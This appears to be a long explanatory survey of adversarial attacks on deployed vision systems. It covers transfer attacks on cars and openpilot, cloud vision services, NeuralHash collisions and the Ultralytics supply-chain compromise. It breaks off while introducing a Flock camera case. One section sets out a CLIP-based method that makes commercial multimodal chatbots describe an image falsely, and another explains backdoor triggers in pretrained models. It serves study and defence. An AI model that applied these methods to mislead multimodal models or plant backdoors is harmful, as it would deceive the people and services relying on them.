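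The transfer estimates average about 13%, which is closer than the original papers' rates to the 6.67% measured on the cars. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that both successful attacks fooled stores stop signs, and the only car that doesn't store them was never fooled. The products must also differ in some other way, perhaps in the model, its training data or the score required before displaying a sign. A map is an unlikely cause, because no map would show signs placed temporarily on a roof.

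Fake signs may be a bigger threat to these cars than hidden ones. The same calculation gives a transfer success rate of 64.2% for SIB's fake stop sign. Wang and colleagues didn't test fake signs on the four cars, so the study doesn't show whether this estimate holds for a commercial system. They reported their results to all the manufacturers concerned.

### A product whose own model is public

The company comma.ai publishes the code and model of its openpilot software, so outsiders can study them directly. Drivers can add openpilot to more than 80 models of car by mounting a camera on the windscreen. Among other things, it steers to keep the car in the centre of its lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) computed patterns for the road surface that would make openpilot steer out of the lane.

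In this system, a network finds the lane lines in each frame, and a controller works out a path between them and turns the wheel, so an attacker has no box or class to suppress. The controller limits how fast the wheel can turn, so one misread frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The attacker's pattern therefore has to keep working as the car drifts, even though each small movement changes the camera's next image.

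Sato and colleagues built this feedback into the calculation. Their program predicts how the car will respond to a pattern, redraws the road as it would look from the new position, and adjusts the pattern to work over the whole sequence of frames. The gradient can't pass through the controller, so the program instead uses a loss based on how much the detected lane lines bend. The finished pattern is grey and looks like dirt on a road repair. It is no brighter than the real lane lines and leaves them visible.

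The researchers took 40 ten-second clips of ordinary driving and tried to push the car both left and right in each, for a total of 80 scenarios. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios, depending on how faint the pattern was, and took about 0.9 seconds on average.

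Much of the method's success came from the feedback calculation. With a patch 12 metres long, the full method worked in 66.25% of scenarios. A version that averaged over random positions and angles in a single frame, as Thys and colleagues did for their cardboard square, never worked at that length. An attacker who has openpilot can study the network together with the steering software around it, which a detector's weights alone would not allow.

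In most of these trials, the researchers pasted the pattern into recorded video. To check that a printed pattern would work, they built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and filmed it with openpilot's camera. With the pattern in place, the software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the program had predicted. On the plain road, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right. In driving-simulator tests with a 70-metre patch, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

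The researchers also drove a real Toyota Camry at 28 mph towards cardboard boxes beside its lane. It hit them in all ten attack runs and in none of the ten ordinary ones. The automatic emergency braking never engaged, and the collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average less than half a second before impact. The team fed false lane positions from the simulator directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road, so the runs show only what the car does after its lane model has failed. No trial used a printed pattern with a moving car.

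Anyone setting up a full-size attack would also be easy to notice, because they would have to lay the patch in a traffic lane. The patches in the main experiment were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long.

Updates give openpilot's users some protection, even though every version is public. The main tests used a version from December 2019, but Sato and colleagues also computed attacks on three versions with very different networks. Each attack succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios on the version it was computed for, but transferred to the other versions at an average rate of 63%. An attacker would need to know roughly when the owner last updated the software, or compute the attack again for the latest release.

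Simple filters gave less protection. The researchers tried five ways of cleaning up the camera image before the network receives it, such as compression and blurring. At any setting that did not impair normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

The gap between the attack success rates of 97.5% on openpilot and 6.67% on the four closed cars suggests that full access helps a great deal, but it doesn't measure how much, because the tests differed in other ways. Sato and colleagues designed their attack for one product, while Wang and colleagues reused general attacks on products they knew little about. Pushing a car out of its lane takes about a second of sustained error, but hiding a sign from a system with memory takes continuous errors throughout the approach. The openpilot figure also comes from edited video, while the figure for the closed cars comes from printed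 signs on a roof. Wang and colleagues estimate that hiding attacks with full access succeed 5% to 45% of the time, so publishing the four cars' models might have raised the success rate much less than the comparison implies.

A fairer test would try the openpilot patterns on a closed-source lane-centring system, which Sato and colleagues couldn't do. They chose openpilot because it was the only lane-centring product with public code, which is also one reason its weaknesses are better documented than its competitors'.

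### Two ways into a closed car

A determined customer may be able to extract a private model from a product. In 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, reverse engineered Tesla's Autopilot. According to Sato and colleagues, the lab then used white stickers on the road to make a Tesla follow a lane that wasn't there.

The stickers were on a stretch of road without lane markings, so there was no real line to conflict with the false one. Sato and colleagues tested a stronger version of the attack against openpilot on roads with markings. They drew solid white lines across the patch area at every possible angle and kept the best result. Lines within a 12-metre area worked in only 2.5% of scenarios, although those within a 36-metre area worked in 53.75%. Autopilot might have responded differently from openpilot, but the lab's result doesn't show that a few stickers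 would mislead it on an ordinary marked road.

Reverse engineering a car's computer takes specialists and a car to experiment on, and a public release saves the attacker both.

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee developed altered speed limit signs using their own classifiers, then showed them to a camera from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers. A small piece of tape on a 35 mph sign caused a car with this camera to read the limit as 85 mph. The researchers needed neither the camera's model nor a published copy of it. It is unclear how much their own classifiers helped, since someone might have found such a simple change by trial and error.

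### Image-recognition services

Online services are easier to test than cars, because anyone can pay to submit pictures. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. They tested two tasks, naming the object in a photograph and classifying a face as male or female, though Google doesn't offer the second.

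The researchers trained small surrogate models that differed in architecture, depth, training pictures and whether they started from a public pretrained model. Combining these surrogates with nine attack methods gave 180 settings. The researchers applied each setting to 200 pictures, producing 36,000 altered pictures per task, and sent them to the services without using the replies to improve the attack.

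It was difficult to define a successful attack, because a service may answer "sports" for a picture of a baseball or return several labels with different scores. Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable answers for each object by hand, ignored labels below a minimum score, and counted an attack as successful if no acceptable answer remained. This measure can also count pictures that the service would have got wrong without the attack.

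On average the attacks did poorly. For objects, they succeeded 23.2% of the time on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on AWS and 6.4% on Alibaba. These averages cover one family of surrogates and are the rates an attacker could expect from picking a setting at random. The attack method mattered more than anything else the attacker controlled. Methods that take one large step along the gradient, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), worked best, while those that search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate did worst.

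Mao and colleagues fitted the results with a statistical model that adds the effects of service, method and surrogate. For FGSM on VGG-16, a well-chosen surrogate, the model gives a success rate of about 45% on Google and 29% on AWS. An attacker who had read the paper could therefore expect a success rate on AWS several times the average.

Starting the surrogate from a public pretrained model helped little. For objects, it lowered the attack's success rate by about two percentage points, but raised it by about the same amount when the attacker wanted the service to return one particular wrong label. For faces, it raised the success rate slightly. The pretrained surrogates were more accurate, but accuracy alone didn't make their mistakes more like those of the services.

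A test with random noise produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with claims about surrogates. The researchers randomly raised or lowered each colour value by a tenth of its full range, about 25 levels out of 255. Without using gradients, they kept drawing new noise until it fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts.

| Service | Average of the computed attacks | Random noise |
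|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The noise beat the average computed attack on every service. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the noise changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed, while many of the computed attacks change most values much less. Mao and colleagues found that success correlated much more closely with the total change to a picture than with the largest change to any one value. FGSM also changes nearly every value by the maximum, so some of its advantage may come from the size of the change rather than from information about the surrogate.

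A change of 25 levels is also large. The researchers could see mild noise in the pictures, and most of the digital experiments described earlier allowed only 8 or 16 levels. Some of the apparent transfer is probably due to the ordinary difficulty of recognising a grainy photograph, which an attacker can cause without using a model.

No service was the most resistant to every kind of attack. Alibaba resisted attacks well when the attacker wanted any wrong answer but poorly when the attacker wanted a particular one, and Baidu did the opposite. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the companies on these results, which cover ten kinds of object and depend on the hand-made lists. The services have also had years to change since the tests. The researchers told the companies about the experiment, and AWS and Baidu acknowledged the message.

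### Public CLIP models against commercial chatbots

Three years later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported far higher success against a newer kind of model, which accepts pictures as well as text and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, they altered photographs so that these models would describe something else, and they claim success rates above 90% against three OpenAI models.

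Their surrogates were three public versions of CLIP. Where Hu and colleagues pushed a picture's features away from their original values, Li and colleagues pull them towards the features of a second picture of the attacker's choice, so that a photograph of one thing comes to resemble another in the eyes of the model. The quantity to maximise is

average over the surrogates of cos(f(crop of altered picture), f(chosen picture))

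where f is a surrogate's list of features and cos is the same cosine measure that Hu and colleagues used. At each of 300 steps, the program cuts a random piece out of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size, and changes it slightly to increase this average. No colour value may move by more than 16 levels.

The random cropping is the main new idea. Earlier attacks compared whole pictures and produced a faint, even noise that worked on the surrogate but had little effect on other models. When every large piece of the altered picture has to resemble the chosen one, the program adds recognisable details. Li and colleagues found that comparing whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial models. This agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that an attack fitted too closely to its surrogate transfers badly.

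To score an attempt, the researchers asked the commercial model to describe both the altered picture and the chosen one, and had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as a success. They also labelled each chosen picture with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered one. The table gives results for 100 pictures.

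| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | About half the keywords or more | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The claim of over 90% holds for the OpenAI models on the most lenient measure. Whether that measure is good enough depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic check may need only for the model to describe it as something harmless, while someone who wants the model to report a particular false scene would fail most of the time. Models that reason at length before answering were no more resistant than the others. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning works on text, after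 the same vision component has processed the picture.

The low figures for Claude show that the attack doesn't work equally well on every product, but the experiment doesn't show why. OpenAI created CLIP, so its later models might have more in common with it than Claude does. This is only a guess, and the attack also worked on Google's Gemini in most cases.

Smaller changes succeeded much less often. With a limit of 8 levels, the success rate was 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5. With 4 levels, the rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%. Like the image-scaling attack, this one threatens only services that accept uploads. All six models in the table date from early 2025 or before and have successors, so these rates may not apply to current models.

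The evidence for transfer is nevertheless stronger here than in the test of the four cloud services, because random noise can make a model miss a baseball but can't make it describe a child eating cake. The new attack can also be compared with older ones that had the same aim and the same limit of 16 levels. One of these, AttackVLM, used the same three CLIP models one at a time and succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on any of the commercial models. Using several surrogates together explains only part of the improvement to 95%, since the new attack lost about 40% of its success without that feature.

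Both attacks used the same weights, and most of the improvement came from a better way of using them. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021, four years before this attack appeared. A developer who tests a model before release against the best attacks then known can therefore underestimate how much the release will eventually help attackers.

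## Measurements of how far deployed vision software relies on public parts

A public detector is most useful to an attacker when many products run it or a model derived from it. The most direct counts of such products come from phone apps, because anyone can download and unpack an app, while outsiders can rarely check what a shop camera or a car runs.

### Apps that resemble public models

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 62,822 Android apps from image-related categories on Google Play, such as photography and shopping. They unpacked each app and looked for models in TensorFlow Lite, a Google format for running neural networks on phones. They found 267 working models in 101 apps, and nearly all were of the type developers commonly use for images.

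To see which models were related, they wrote each one out as a list of layers and compared the lists in pairs:

similarity = 2 × L_match / L_total

L_match is the length of the longest sequence of layers that appears in the same order in both models, and L_total is the number of layers in both models combined. If one model has 30 layers, the other has 34 and 28 of them match, the similarity is (2 × 28)/(30 + 34), or 0.875. For pairs that scored at least 0.8, Huang and colleagues also measured the longest unbroken run of layers with identical weights, as a share of all the layers.

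Of the 267 models, 182 were identical copies from Mobile Vision, a ready-made Google toolkit. The researchers compared the other 85 with the models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection. In their results, 43 of the 85 (51%) had a structural similarity above 0.8 to a public model, but the paper's introduction and conclusion give 61%. About half of the 43 matched versions of MobileNet, a small network that Google designed for phones. Together, the toolkit copies and the 43 similar models make up 225 of the 267 (84%).

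That figure may overstate the sharing of weights, because a developer can take MobileNet's structure and train it from scratch. Only six of the 43 models scored above 95% in the comparison of weights, but that comparison can understate similarity. It treats a layer as different if fine-tuning has changed even one number slightly, so a model could score close to zero and still be very similar to its public parent.

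Huang and colleagues then attacked ten of the apps' models, all fine-tuned from MobileNet. They had copies of these models, but most attacks need a model in a form that allows further training, so they used the public parent model to compute how to alter each picture. For comparison, they also ran "blind" attacks computed on a randomly chosen public model. They used 11 attack methods and ten pictures per app. The success rate was the share of altered pictures that the app's model misclassified and in which two researchers couldn't see the alteration.

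The attacks succeeded 23% of the time with the parent and 7% without it. The table shows five of the ten apps.

| What the app's model identifies | Similarity to the public parent | Success using the parent | Success using a random public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled fruit | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| General objects | 48% | 26% | 0% |
| Plants | 75% | 27% | 15% |
| Pokémon characters | 97% | 45% | 20% |
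| Skin cancers | 98% | 57% | 31% |

Apps that had changed the parent least were the easiest to fool, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten apps. But some of the errors were probably not caused by the attacks. On the skin-cancer model, ten of the 11 blind attacks scored exactly 30%, and so did several of the weaker attacks computed on the parent. The model probably gets three of the ten pictures wrong even when they are unaltered. If so, the true effect of the attack on this model may be nearer 27 points than 57, but Huang and colleagues don't give the error rate on unaltered pictures.

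An attacker who can't open the product has to guess its parent model. MobileNet classifiers account for 21 of the 85 models, so always guessing MobileNet would be right about a quarter of the time. With a success rate of 23% for right guesses and 7% for wrong ones, attacks would succeed about 11% of the time on average. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten apps and on general-purpose attacks. Methods designed for a shared parent, such as the one Hu and colleagues used on models derived from CLIP, can do far more damage.

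*Smart App Attack* (2022) describes a similar attack, which worked with various public models, datasets, fine-tuning approaches and attack methods. Its examples are apps that recognise skin cancer, traffic signs and banknotes. A wrong answer from any of these could hurt the user. However, the user chooses the picture, so an attacker would need some way to alter what the user photographs.

### Private models that anyone can unpack

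A private model that ships inside an app may be as easy to get as a published one. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how often developers protect such models. They collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant, and searched them for machine-learning libraries and model files in many formats. They found models in 1,468 apps, or 3.1%.

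To tell whether a file was encrypted, the researchers measured its entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score close to 8, while ordinary model files mostly score between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) had no protection, so anyone could copy their models by downloading and unpacking the app. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models protected them, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 (65%) were unprotected, although the paper gives the percentage as 77%.

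Encryption also offers only limited protection, because the phone must decrypt a model before running it. Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phones and copied the decrypted models from memory. They selected 82 apps and got the machine-learning feature to run in 29. They couldn't run it in the others, often because those apps required something like a local bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29. They deliberately used a simple method, so a more skilled attacker would probably do better.

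Those models also turned up in many other apps, 347 in total, because vendors such as the Chinese company SenseTime sell the same model to many customers. The most widely shared one appeared in 81 apps. It checks that the camera is pointed at a live person rather than a photograph. Loan apps use it to verify identity.

Many products can share a weakness because they use the same model, even if nobody has published it. Someone who extracts a popular commercial model gets the exact weights that dozens of apps use, so a similar public model is much less useful to them. Outsiders have also extracted NeuralHash, Apple's network for matching images, from the company's software. A public release matters more for equipment such as a car, which is harder to buy and open than an app.

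Sun and colleagues didn't try to fool the models or check whether they came from public ones. In a test on 219 apps known to contain models, their search missed 30. Another 109 apps had the libraries but no model, presumably because they download it after installation.

Models that run on a company's server are a bigger gap in both studies. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used remote services from Google, Amazon or Baidu, 182 of which also had a model on the phone. Among apps with either a remote service or a model on the phone, about 44% used only a remote service. But most of these services handled speech or text, and only 266 apps used remote vision. An app that sends pictures to its developer's own server would not have shown up, and that server could be running an unchanged public detector.

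Both sets of apps date from 2020 or earlier, and the percentages may have changed a lot since then.

### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

Developers can provide information about systems that researchers can't unpack. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues anonymously surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, between April and July 2023. Each respondent described one project. Among other things, the researchers asked which parts of the system a third party could reach.

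| Part of the system | Outsiders have access | Outsiders have no access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

The remaining respondents gave no answer or described some other level of access. An evasion attack with full access requires both the model and a way to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents reported both. A larger share, 34.6%, reported the access needed for evasion attacks that don't require the model.

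Query limits tended to be strict or absent. Outsiders could submit nothing in 36.5% of projects, fewer than 100 inputs in about 16%, and unlimited inputs in about another 16%. Grosse and colleagues compared these limits with 11 published query attacks, eight of which need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Because only 4.8% of respondents had a limit in that range, Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume an unusual setting. The mismatch is smaller than it appears, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more, and about 24% of respondents had a higher limit or none.

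The 4.1% figure for full access suggests that attackers rarely hold the deployed model, though they may be able to download the model it was built from. In the same survey, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune a third party's model, while 24.3% use no third-party models. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded detector and keeps the result private can truthfully say that outsiders have no access to the model, but an attacker can still download the parent and use it as a surrogate. Grosse and colleagues don't report how many of the third-party models were public, so the number of projects exposed in this way is unknown.

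Developers can also be wrong about their own systems. When Sun and colleagues warned 12 companies that their apps leaked models, five replied, and one of them hadn't known that its model could leak. A developer at that company would have answered in a survey that outsiders had no access to the model. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only the routes practitioners know about. They also discarded some questions, including how easily the respondent would notice an attack, because the answers clustered too closely around the middle of the scale to be informative.

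The survey's respondents were recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI professionals, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The reported margin of error of about 6% assumes a random sample, which this wasn't.

The survey also covers all kinds of AI, and few of the projects resemble a detector. More than half the respondents worked with inputs of at most 1,000 numbers, whereas a 640 × 640 colour image has over a million. A bank that scores loan applications has little reason to let strangers submit inputs, but a street camera takes input from everyone who walks past. The figures are useful for showing how varied access is, but not for estimating how many cameras run public weights, which neither the survey nor the app studies measured.

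### The Ultralytics compromise

Companies that build on a public model also depend on whoever can change it. Most users of Ultralytics' YOLO software install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python software. Ultralytics keeps the source code on GitHub, where an automated process builds each new version and uploads it to PyPI. In December 2024, an attacker used that process to distribute malicious code.

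PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) identifies four harmful versions, released by two methods. For the first two, the attacker tampered with cached files that the automated process reused when building a release. The harmful code therefore never appeared in the source code on GitHub, where other developers might have seen it. For the last two, the attacker uploaded directly to PyPI with an access token that nobody had revoked. PyPI found no security flaw in its own service.

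Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives the times:

| Version | Available on PyPI (UTC) | Duration | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December 20:51 to 5 December 09:15 | About 12 hours | Build cache |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December 12:47 to 13:47 | 1 hour | Build cache |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December 01:41 to 10:08 | About 8.5 hours | Stolen token |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December 02:27 to 10:09 | About 7.5 hours | Stolen token |

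Allowing for the overlap, at least one bad version was available for about 22 hours, during which anyone who requested the latest version could get the attacker's code.

The code installed XMRig, a program that uses the victim's processor to earn the cryptocurrency Monero. Users complained that their processors were running at full capacity, and Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers, blocked some of their accounts for mining. One user noticed that the package on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub.

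Glenn Jocher, the founder of Ultralytics, wrote on GitHub that someone appeared to have injected the code into "the pypi deployment workflow itself", as quoted in TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. The company stopped its automatic releases and blocked a GitHub account it had traced to Hong Kong. But it had already released version 8.3.42 without finding the cause, and the security company ReversingLabs noted that this version contained the same code. The release notes for the next version, 8.3.43, list a "PyPI publishing security fix", and Jocher said it resolved the problem. However, the old token still worked, and the attacker used it two days later.

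According to Snyk, a researcher had already warned Ultralytics about the flaw in the automatic process on 14 August 2024. The company fixed it the same day but reintroduced it ten days later.

The developers of ComfyUI, a program for making images with AI, said the miner in the first two versions affected Mac and Linux computers but not Windows ones. They suspected the attacker was targeting servers. ComfyUI itself doesn't need Ultralytics, but some of its most popular add-ons do, so people could have installed the miner without choosing to install a detector. PyPI and Snyk don't say how many computers the miner reached.

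These accounts describe theft of computing power and credentials, and none mentions a change to the detector's output. But code that can install a miner could probably also replace a model's weights or delete some of its bounding boxes. A camera altered this way would have run at its normal speed, without the heavy processor use that was one of the main signs of the miner.

PyPI said in its account that it was working on a "quarantine" status, which would stop people from installing a suspect release during an investigation. In March 2026 an attacker compromised LiteLLM, a package for working with language models. The bad versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). That is much shorter than the earlier 12 hours, though one case can't show that the new status works in general.

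### Backdoors in pretrained models

An attacker can also tamper with the weights and leave the code alone. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has trained into a model, so that it works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. If x is an ordinary picture with correct answer y, and T(x) is the same picture with the trigger added, then a backdoored classifier f gives

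f(x) = y, but f(T(x)) = y*

where y* is the answer the attacker wants. To train it, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training pictures and labels them y*, and the network learns the false rule along with the true ones.

A backdoored detector might find people reliably unless they wore a badge with a small checked square. A buyer who tested it on 10,000 ordinary photographs would measure normal accuracy, because none would contain the badge. An adversarial patch could also hide a person from a detector, but the attacker has to compute the patch to exploit mistakes the model already makes, while a backdoor's author chooses the trigger in advance and can make it as plain as they like.

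Hintersdorf and colleagues report that altering less than 10% of the training data is often enough to plant a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues cite a review of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 of which altered between 10% and 30% of the data, and object that outsiders can rarely alter that much of a company's data. The objection is fair if the attacker has to slip pictures into someone else's training set, but someone who trains and publishes a model controls all of its data.

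Among the respondents who told Grosse and colleagues that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources, and 47.1% took none. Someone could still affect that 10% by altering public pictures at the source, without touching the companies' own copies.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, because it changes the weights to reduce the loss on the new owner's pictures. If none of those pictures contains the trigger, the model's wrong response to the trigger adds nothing to the loss, so training does not directly correct it. The response may still fade as a side effect of other changes. It is more likely to survive if the developer freezes the early layers and trains only the last ones, as the makers of the Pokémon and skin-cancer apps appear to have done.

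In *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on backdoors, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a network that classified American road signs, then kept its early layers and retrained the later ones on Swedish signs. The retrained network was still less accurate when the trigger appeared, although the Swedish training pictures didn't contain it. Replacing the last layers gives the attacker less control, because the wrong answer they originally chose may no longer be among the classes, but that may not matter if they only want the camera to make a mistake.

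Researchers have developed methods for finding altered training pictures and triggers. Hintersdorf and colleagues say it is unclear whether publishers of open models have used these methods, and that even a model that passed such checks would carry no guarantee. A company that downloads only the weights can't inspect the training pictures, so it has to test the model itself or trust the publisher.

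## Recorded cases and studies of real attackers

In an experiment, the researcher decides what the attacker knows and which target to attack. Outside the laboratory, people have extracted a model from a product in use, or picked a public detector to practise on, and published accounts of what happened. These accounts are few, and most come from people who wanted to prove a point, but they cover steps that experiments usually skip, such as obtaining the model.

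### Apple's image-matching network

In August 2021 Apple described a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photographs that customers upload to iCloud, its online storage service. A neural network called NeuralHash would have computed a 96-bit perceptual hash of each photograph, a short code that similar images share or nearly share. The software would then have compared this code with those of images that child safety organisations had already identified, rather than judging what the photograph showed.

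Apple (2021) planned several checks before reporting an account. The phone would compare each photograph's hash with an encrypted database and upload the photograph with an encrypted result that the phone itself could not read. Apple's servers could read these results only once an account had passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. Apple would then check a reduced copy of each matching picture using a second perceptual hash kept on its servers. Finally, a person would look at the copies and decide whether to close the account and report its owner.

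Apple set the threshold to protect customers from accidental matches. In its own test, 100 million innocent photographs produced three false matches, but to be safe it assumed a rate of one in a million. If errors at that rate were independent, a library of five million photographs would contain five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion. This calculation does not apply to someone who makes false matches on purpose, who can make 30 as easily as one, so Apple added the second hash to guard against deliberate matches.

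A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found NeuralHash already present in the iPhone's operating system and published a tool that converts it to a standard format, so that it runs on other computers. Within hours, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*, researchers had produced a collision, two completely different images with the same hash. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, called it the first collision.

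This case is the closest on record to a before-and-after test of access. The network hadn't changed, and nobody had shown a collision until the day outsiders could run it freely. But Apple had also just announced what the network was for, which gave people a reason to attack it, so the lack of collisions before August 2021 may partly reflect a lack of interest. The few hours between the conversion and the collision are better evidence, because public interest can't have changed much in that time.

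The conversion also let outsiders check Apple's claims. Apple said NeuralHash could recognise a picture after resizing and cropping. In early tests quoted by Schneier, it tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation.

### Apple's reply and Rescorla's argument

Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted network was a generic version, not the final one. It also said that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret, because researchers were supposed to inspect the phone's software and confirm that it worked as described. Apple did intend to keep the second hash private.

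Apple's description of the checks gives deliberately altered images as the reason for the second hash. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) dates that description to 13 August, five days before Schneier's post, so Schneier was too harsh when he complained that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole".

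Eric Rescorla, who writes about internet security, thought the collision changed little. In Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, he distinguishes two ways to abuse the system. In evasion, an attacker alters an illegal picture so that its hash no longer matches. In forgery, an attacker makes an innocent picture that matches and sends it to someone, hoping Apple will report the recipient.

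Changing a single pixel of an image changes its cryptographic hash, so evasion is trivial and forgery is practically impossible. A perceptual hash ignores small changes, so an evader needs the network to check whether a change has worked. This tolerance also makes forgery much easier for someone who has the network, so a public copy helps with both evasion and forgery.

On evasion, Rescorla argued that the plan never depended on catching people who tried to avoid it, since it covered only photographs uploaded to iCloud and users could turn uploading off. To forge a match, an attacker also needed a hash from the database, which Apple kept secret, and had to get past the second hash and the human reviewer. Rescorla expected some hashes to leak, because anyone who has one of the known images can compute its hash.

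He was less sure that the second hash would help. It would do so only if a picture that fooled NeuralHash was unlikely to fool the second network too, and he guessed that Apple had built the two in similar ways. This is again a question of transfer, with NeuralHash as the surrogate and the private hash as the target. He suggested that Apple publish figures on how much the two overlap.

Brad Dwyer of Roboflow ran the colliding pair through CLIP, which told the two images apart. 9to5Mac took this as a sign that a second network would catch forgeries. This is weak evidence because Dwyer tested only one pair, which nobody had designed to fool CLIP. Later attacks on CLIP-based products show that people can optimize an image against several networks at once.

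The human reviewer would still have protected an innocent customer. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Motherboard that forgers could do no more than annoy Apple's reviewers until the company filtered out the fakes. Rescorla also thought review would probably prevent false reports to the police, but he worried about what would happen if the number of pictures became huge.

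Although the converted network used an exact copy of the weights, Ygvar warned that its hashes might differ by a few bits from those computed on an iPhone, because small rounding differences between processors add up over more than 200 layers. The planned system required an exact match, so a forgery that worked on a laptop might have failed on the victim's phone. Rescorla pointed out that Apple would have had the same problem with genuine matches, because different iPhone models also produce slightly different hashes.

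### Collisions without knowledge of the design

Apple withdrew the plan after criticism of its privacy and security, though NeuralHash remains on its devices. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, USENIX Security 2026) reported collisions that required no knowledge of how the network works.

A little arithmetic shows how surprising they are. Among n images there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a 96-bit hash spread images evenly over all its possible codes, each pair would collide with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, so

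expected collisions = n(n − 1)/2 × 2⁻⁹⁶

Finding a collision should then take about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel searched only images of human faces and found several collisions after 2¹⁶ (65,536) evaluations. That many images form about 2.1 billion pairs, and the formula predicts far less than a billionth of a collision among those pairs. For faces, NeuralHash separated pictures no better than an ideal code of about 31 bits would.

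Apple's figure of three false matches in 100 million could still be right, because Apple compared a wide range of photographs with a fixed database rather than faces with one another. But the new result casts doubt on the assumption that errors are independent. A parent's phone may hold hundreds of nearly identical portraits, and if one produces a false match, others may well do so too.

The same study covered PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual hash from Microsoft with a 1,152-bit code. PhotoDNA counts two images as the same when their codes are close enough, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for near-collisions. They found these after roughly 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations, depending on how close the codes had to be. They also found that NeuralHash often gave different codes to images that should have shared one.

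Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full design, but people who could run the function often enough still found the weakness. Apple's planned second hash would have been better protected, because it was to run only on the company's servers and users would never have seen its output. These experiments defeated secrecy about a design, but not control over who can use it, which is a separate protection.

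A search like this finds two colliding images somewhere in a large collection. To frame someone, an attacker would have to choose an entry in Apple's database and make an innocent picture that matches it, which the search doesn't allow. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, researchers could easily make such pictures in 2021 once they had the network. Access to the model would therefore still have helped an attacker.

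### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

The American company Flock sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles and let the police search the records by number plate, make, colour and other features. On 7 August 2026 the security specialist Bill Swearingen and Donut Media, a maker of car videos, drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris past one of these cameras at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. They had wrapped the car in a pattern from Swearingen's project, noRecognition.

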